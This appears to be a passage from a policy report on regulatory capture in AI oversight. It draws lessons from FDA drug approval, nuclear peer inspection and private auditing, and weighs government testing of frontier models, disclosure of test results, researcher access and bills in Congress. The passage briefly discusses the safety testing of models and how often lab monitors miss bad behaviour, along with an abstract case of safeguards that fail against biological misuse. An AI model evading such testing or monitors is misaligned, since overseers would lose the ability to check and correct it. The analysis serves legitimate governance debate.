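- Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs and biological medicines approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent after approval near a deadline. But they were less than half as frequent when the whole review took under 200 days.
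- Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no link between the timing of approval and later warnings or withdrawals. These researchers were FDA officials, as Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials*, noted. They had better records than outsiders but also an interest in the answer.

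The deadlines clearly changed the timing of FDA drug approvals, but their effect on safety is uncertain. Downing and colleagues' result for short reviews suggests that speed itself was not the problem, perhaps because the drugs that are easiest to judge are also reviewed fastest. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, an earlier comparison by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law.

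Even if rushed approvals are more dangerous, company fees may not cause the rush. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in several countries approve unusually many drugs in December and before national holidays, such as Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in East Asia. Drugs approved during these surges also had more reported side effects. The FDA's formal deadlines can't explain a surge in Japan or South Korea. Cohen and colleagues think officials everywhere like to finish pending work before a break, and that they lean towards approval partly because people judge them by how many drugs they approve.

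The user-fee law is a weak example of regulatory capture. Companies wanted it, but so did patients waiting for treatments, and Congress chose it openly. Carpenter and colleagues pointed out that drug companies may lose from hurried approvals, because a withdrawn drug is expensive for its maker. Still, the fees made the FDA dependent on an industry it regulates and on renegotiating the arrangement every five years.

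If the FDA misses a review deadline, the company still can't sell the drug, but under the June 2026 executive order, an AI developer can release its model when the government's testing time runs out. If the testers are slow, they may miss the chance to find a problem before release.

### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Later in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such lessons and inspect every plant. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

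The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including experienced staff from other power companies, to each US nuclear plant about every two years. INPO grades the plant, and the industry's chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare. In *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known study of the system, Joseph Rees (1994) argued that the embarrassment of a bad grade in front of their peers led executives to spend money and attention on safety.

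The title of Rees's book refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power throughout the country. The companies also had a direct financial reason to care about one another's plants, because federal law requires all operators to help pay for a very large accident at any plant. Each could owe up to $5 million per reactor in 1979, and Congress raised this limit to $63 million in 1988. The industry's mutual insurer, founded in 1980, required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums.

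Nuclear plants became much more reliable. In 1980 the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by 1990 it had fewer than two. Reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000. The United States has not had a reactor accident as serious as Three Mile Island since.

Other factors besides INPO contributed to the improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, issued many new requirements after the accident and put its own inspectors at every plant. Operators were gaining experience, and in the 1990s competition between power producers gave them another reason to avoid shutdowns. Because every company joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members. Rees explains convincingly how peer pressure worked, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

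Peer pressure sometimes failed without NRC enforcement. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the chief executive and president soon left.

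The regulator could fail too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the damage. The NRC had also let the owner postpone a shutdown for inspection by several weeks, and its inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

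INPO keeps its plant grades secret, on the theory that staff are more honest when their comments won't become public. A Public Citizen project sued the NRC for reports on safety incidents that INPO had voluntarily given the agency. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep the reports confidential. An AI lab that voluntarily gave CAISI its test results could make a similar argument against releasing them.

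The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. In 1979 most American power companies had a local monopoly, so a company in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to run a reactor without losing business. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and staff, and sharing a safety technique may also show a competitor how to build a better model. They can still share warnings about dangerous flaws, but inspectors borrowed from one lab to examine another would probably learn things that would help their employer compete.

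### Conditions for shared oversight

| Condition | Aircraft certification before 2020 | Drug approval | Nuclear inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the regulator stop the company? | Yes, but it relied heavily on the company's information | Yes | Yes, and it did |
| Who did the delegated or shared checking? | The manufacturer's employees | Government reviewers, partly funded by fees | Industry inspectors and separate government inspectors |
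| Did other companies pay for one company's failure? | Mostly not | Mostly not | Yes, through insurance and tighter rules |
| Could outsiders check the results? | Only after the crashes, for much of the evidence | Yes, for approval dates and later warnings | Government inspection reports, but not INPO's grades |

Three cases can't show which of these conditions mattered most, especially as the industries differ in many other ways. But the comparison between Boeing and Peach Bottom strongly supports giving a regulator both legal power and its own source of knowledge. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it didn't know what MCAS could do. INPO knew what was wrong at Peach Bottom but couldn't close the plant. CAISI is more like INPO, since it can find a dangerous flaw but has no power of its own to stop a release.

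Shared exposure probably helped the nuclear industry a great deal. When Boeing's MAX stopped flying, airlines could order planes from Airbus, so Airbus had little reason to wish it had inspected Boeing's software. AI labs fall in between. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, so trouble at one lab can bring restrictions on another. But no law makes OpenAI pay for an accident at Anthropic, and OpenAI might gain customers if one happened.

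It is less clear that the public has to see everything. INPO's secrecy may have made its inspections more honest, and nuclear safety improved despite it. But the public could also read the NRC's inspection reports, and the NRC could enter a plant without INPO's permission. If the only inspections are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether those inspections have become too lenient.

The drug studies are the best argument for publishing at least basic records. Anyone can find out when the FDA approved a drug and whether the drug later got a warning, so Carpenter could challenge the agency, and its economists could challenge Carpenter's figures. Outsiders can't challenge CAISI's evaluations this way without similar records.

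## What would reduce capture and unequal access?

Public records like the FDA's would let outsiders challenge CAISI's evaluations, but giving CAISI more staff and letting university teams examine unreleased models would require other remedies. An industry that can influence a rule can often influence remedies for capture too, so each proposal also needs checking for ways the labs could use it to their advantage.

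### Less dependence on the labs' knowledge

Officials who can test a model themselves don't have to take the lab's word for what it does. UK AISI has shown that a government can hire people with these skills, but stricter rules would need many more of them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, points out that a proposed requirement for models to pass an assessment before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". If five labs finish a model in the same month and CAISI can test only three, officials have to hold up two models or let them through unexamined, and the labs will press officials to let them through.

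Labs could also hire the testers away. A long ban on joining a lab would make testers harder to recruit, and the evidence that the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient is mixed. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined law firms that defend companies had, on the whole, been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show off their skill. An AI tester might similarly impress a lab by exposing flaws in its model. The more serious risk is that an official judges a model while discussing a job with its maker. Requiring officials to disclose such talks and step aside would address most of that risk.

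Academics need computing power that doesn't come from the companies they study. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. Britain has built public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol. But Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the American pilot, so it was only partly independent of them. Public machines also can't run a closed model unless its owner hands it over, so they mostly help people who study open-weight models.

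Funding is harder to separate from the industry. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks signed a public statement attacking Anthropic's record. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports him saying that numerous safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or future funding if they signed. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and nobody can check what the groups said in private. But the fear is plausible among organisations that need a lab's invitation to do their work.

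A levy on frontier labs would give evaluators and academics another source of money. Legislators could charge each lab a small share of its revenue and have an independent body award the proceeds as grants. If the labs together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1 percent levy would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's budget. Unlike the drug industry's fees, the levy should be permanent and come without deadlines, so that the labs would have less to bargain over. They would surely still lobby over who sat on the awarding body.

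### Publishing terms, meetings and employers

Governments could publish every testing agreement, leaving out only passages that would help an attacker. Readers could then see how long officials have to test a model, which version they get, and whether they may say publicly that they advised against a release. The coalition that wrote to the White House in September has already asked for this kind of disclosure for the administration's testing framework. Labs could evade a publication rule by moving awkward promises into side letters, so the rule would have to cover any written understanding about the tests.

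Publishing meeting logs is the easiest remedy to adopt. The European Commission already publishes a register of its senior officials' meetings, and CAISI and UK AISI could do the same. A log doesn't record what anyone said, and lobbyists can avoid it by telephoning instead. But if a start-up sees that a lab has had five meetings on a draft rule, it can at least ask for one of its own.

Standards committees could adopt some of the rules for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission has rejected this, but its 2016 rules don't exclude every member with a commercial interest. People the Commission appoints as individuals must act independently and declare their interests. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups can also join as open representatives of an interest if they are on the EU's lobbying register. JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards, could admit companies'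 experts in the same way and publicly name their employers. Consultants would also have to name their clients, since a company could otherwise send a consultant in place of an employee.

### How much to publish about a dangerous model

Publishing test results involves a trade-off between two reasonable aims. Suppose CAISI spends three weeks testing an unreleased model. With the safeguards off, the model can guide a biology graduate through a step where most amateurs fail when trying to grow a dangerous virus. With the safeguards on, testers still get this help in 4 of 200 attempts. The lab strengthens the safeguards, CAISI makes 50 more attempts, all fail, and the lab releases the model.

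To judge whether CAISI was too lenient, outsiders would need the prompts, the model's answers and officials' reasons for accepting the fix. But the prompts show how to get around the safeguards, and the answers may show how to grow the virus. An attacker could learn which model to try and what to ask from even a one-line finding. Anthropic and OpenAI didn't name any algorithms when they announced their cryptographic discoveries in December, but they still alerted hostile intelligence services that there was something to find.

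Full publication could also reduce testing as long as testing remains voluntary. If two of the five labs refused the next round because they expected embarrassing results, the public would have complete reports on three models and nothing on the two that may have needed testing most.

Most of the information outsiders need to check the government's work is safe to publish. Soon after a model's release, CAISI could publish the model's name, the test dates, the versions tested, whether it found a serious weakness, whether it confirmed the repair, and whether its testers had advised a delay. A panel of security-cleared scientists from outside CAISI and the labs could read the rest and report whether the evidence supported the decision.

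In the example, CAISI accepted rather weak evidence that the new safeguards worked. Even if they had changed nothing and the model still helped in 2 percent of attempts, there would be about a 36 percent chance (0.98^50) that all 50 of CAISI's new attempts would fail. The panel could object publicly without describing the virus, the prompts or the step.

The panel should decide whether disputed passages stay secret, because both the lab and CAISI have reasons to call embarrassing material dangerous. If the law required labs to submit models, they could no longer threaten to withdraw. Until then, CAISI may have to settle for publishing the short list, which would still be far more than it publishes now.

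### A legal right to study AI models

A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers even after they published an unflattering paper, whereas a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. Belgium has had such a law for ordinary security research since 2023. It protects people who look for flaws without the owner's permission if they do no more than necessary, report promptly to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's consent. A version for AI would also have to stop labs from closing researchers' accounts. The labs would probably focus their lobbying on the definition of good faith. If it required a lab's approval before publication, the lab could deny protection to researchers whose results it disliked.

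A safe harbour doesn't help researchers who can't access a model. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring companies to hand over data they would rather keep. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

1. A researcher applies to a national regulator. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, be able to keep the data secure and promise to publish the results free of charge.
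2. The regulator in the country where the company is based checks that the project needs the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for a change, on the ground that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. It must propose an alternative.
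5. The regulator decides.

Under a similar law for AI, a university team might study a closed model's activations through a secure connection, or see records of how often a lab's monitors miss bad behaviour. The regulator would choose the researchers, so a team the lab had never worked with would have the same chance of getting access as METR.

The results so far are modest. The EU adopted the law in 2022, but researchers could apply for non-public data only from 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. A year is too short to judge the system by the studies it produces. Another part of Article 40, on data that is already public, has been in use longer, and companies' resistance to it suggests that a right of access needs a regulator willing to impose fines. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures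 that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

Article 40 would also be too slow for AI. The regulator has up to 80 working days, nearly four months, to process an application, and a lab may have replaced the model by then. Approving teams before they ask for a particular model would save most of this time. Another weakness is that many applications go to the Irish regulator, because many large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. A country that depends on an industry for jobs and taxes may be reluctant to upset it. An EU-wide body would be harder for one industry to pressure.

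### Paying outsiders and giving them power

Small groups could take part in more consultations if someone paid for their time. California has long done this in decisions about electricity and gas prices. A group that speaks for customers can claim its costs if it makes a "substantial contribution" to a decision, and the utilities pay and pass the cost on to customers. The state's utilities commission judges whether a group has contributed, mainly by whether the commission adopted at least some of the group's arguments. This discourages time-wasting, but a group has to wait for its money and may get none if the commission wrongly rejects its arguments.

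AI regulators could make groups' funding depend less on pleasing officials by paying a fixed sum in advance and choosing recipients partly by lottery from qualified applicants. Some of the money would go to groups with little to say.

Payment alone might give a public-interest group little power. In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a much bigger role for such groups. A company and a regulator that deal with each other for years can learn to solve problems without going to court, but the same familiarity makes capture and corruption easier. The usual precautions, such as rotating officials between posts or giving them less discretion, also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep the cooperation and add a public-interest group with three powers: access to all the information the regulator has, a seat at its negotiations with companies, and the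 same right as the regulator to take a company to court.

For AI, such a group would read CAISI's full report, attend the meeting where the lab proposed a fix, and sue if the lab broke the law. A lab with a bad fix would have to persuade both CAISI and the group to accept it. But the right to sue would help little under a voluntary testing agreement, because a lab that ignores CAISI's findings breaks no law.

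A lab could also capture the group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that one that became too comfortable with industry could lose it. Hendrycks's story suggests that competition may not help much if all the likely candidates depend on the same donors. A trade union or patients' association funded by its members might be harder to capture than an AI safety non-profit, but it would need to hire technical staff. In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Daniel Schwarcz studied consumer representatives in American insurance regulation, a less dangerous field, and was cautiously positive about them.

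### Who should do the checking?

A government regulator has no clients to lose and can use classified information about real attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from nothing. But if one agency does all the testing, a mistake or a political favour affects every model.

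Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable risk of a given kind of accident, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would supervise a few regulators instead of every AI company. The regulators could also pay their technical staff more than a civil service does.

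Companies might also choose the most lenient regulator, and research on other inspections suggests that this is a serious danger. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and colleagues examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

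Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licences of lax regulators. That works if failures are frequent enough to show which regulators are lax. Suppose the labs under a strict regulator have a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and those under a lax one have a 2 percent chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 97.5 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one has a 90 percent chance. An official who initially thought a regulator equally likely to be strict or lax would still think it 48 percent likely to be lax after five clean years. The official would have to inspect the regulator's work directly, which requires technical staff that the system was supposed to let the government do without.

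Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that government-approved private bodies certify AI labs that volunteer. Certified labs would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. If a certifier was negligent, the government could revoke its approval, and every lab it had certified would lose that protection, which would give labs a reason to avoid careless certifiers.

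The threat to revoke a certifier's approval would be hard to carry out if one certifier covered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, because all three would be exposed to lawsuits at once. Protection from lawsuits also removes a check that doesn't depend on the regulator. A court can hold a lab responsible even if officials are too friendly with it, and a lawsuit can make internal documents public. Clark's company and OpenAI, where Ball now works according to the notes on contributors in Ziosi, would both be subject to these systems. The arguments can still be judged on their merits, but these are the two proposals that would let labs choose who checks them.

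The United States is about to try private auditing with fewer safeguards than either plan. The six companies that signed the voluntary White House accord in September are due to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, so they will choose their auditors before the standards are due. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a professional auditor asks for rules, partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

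*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a way to make pollution audits more honest. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors in this group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

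The same rules would suit AI audits. A government could license several evaluators, assign them to labs at random, pay them from the levy and have its own testers repeat some of their work. Random assignment would be harder with so few qualified teams, and a model's danger is harder to measure than smoke. But the experiment is good evidence that private auditors can report honestly if the company they audit doesn't choose or pay them.

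### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
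| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised in November | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
| Who decides on release | The lab, unless the government blocks it | The government, which must approve first | The lab, if the model meets government standards and the commerce secretary doesn't block it |

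All three would write into law some of the power over releases that the government now gets through voluntary agreements and export controls. The FRONTIER Act is otherwise the mildest, with no binding federal safety standards. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, announced the original bill in July with sponsors from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Trahan dropped this provision in a revision that Obernolte has not formally backed.

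Independent verification organisations would gain the most access under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts. The bills could repeat the problem of the emissions garages unless the regulator assigns the verifiers or closely checks their work. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) criticised the July version of FRONTIER for lacking truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. Without such records, a lab can reconstruct a decision months later and leave out the warnings it ignored.

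Targeted News Service recorded the introduction of Schiff's MONITOR Act, the only one of the three that would require approval for every advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. Under a statute, labs could at least know what standard their models had to meet, which Anthropic and OpenAI didn't know in June. But the power to approve every release would also let officials seek something in return each time, so the bill's effect on capture would depend on whether they had to publish the reasons for their decisions.

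The SAFE AI Act would do the most to change who has access. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models even before the labs used them internally, so officials would no longer need the labs' permission. The regulator could limit how fast a lab's models improve, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Sara Jacobs's office promises civil penalties and due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders" on the text. Publishing a list of the people they consulted would help outsiders judge the result.

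The act's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem. Evaluators who work inside a lab for years may also come to share its outlook, as bank supervisors sometimes do with the banks they oversee. Rotating evaluators between labs would help, though they would lose some of the knowledge they had built up. University researchers would gain less than officials under any of the three, because the new powers that Hashim and colleagues describe go to the government or the verifiers. A right of access for vetted researchers, modelled on Article 40, would have to be added.

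Anthropic has offered Congress its own remedy in a confidential draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster as large as those California's law covers, and only from certain causes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting, says that labs could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Evaluators would still have a reason to go easy on the lab. If an evaluator earning $3 million a year from a lab wrote a harsh report, the lab would have to pay for it but could hire someone else the next year, and the evaluator would know this beforehand.

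Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the draft's policies are sensible and that it has openly advocated them since June. The leak let outsiders see a company's exact request in writing, which they rarely can. If Congress passes a law with the same "imminent" test or the same rule on payment, outsiders will be able to trace the wording to the draft.

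None of the three proposals is likely to pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. California may act sooner. A report commissioned by Governor Newsom and published on 18 November recommends independent monitors inside labs and state power to order emergency shutdowns. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised that, starting in January, he will work with the legislature on the report's recommendations.
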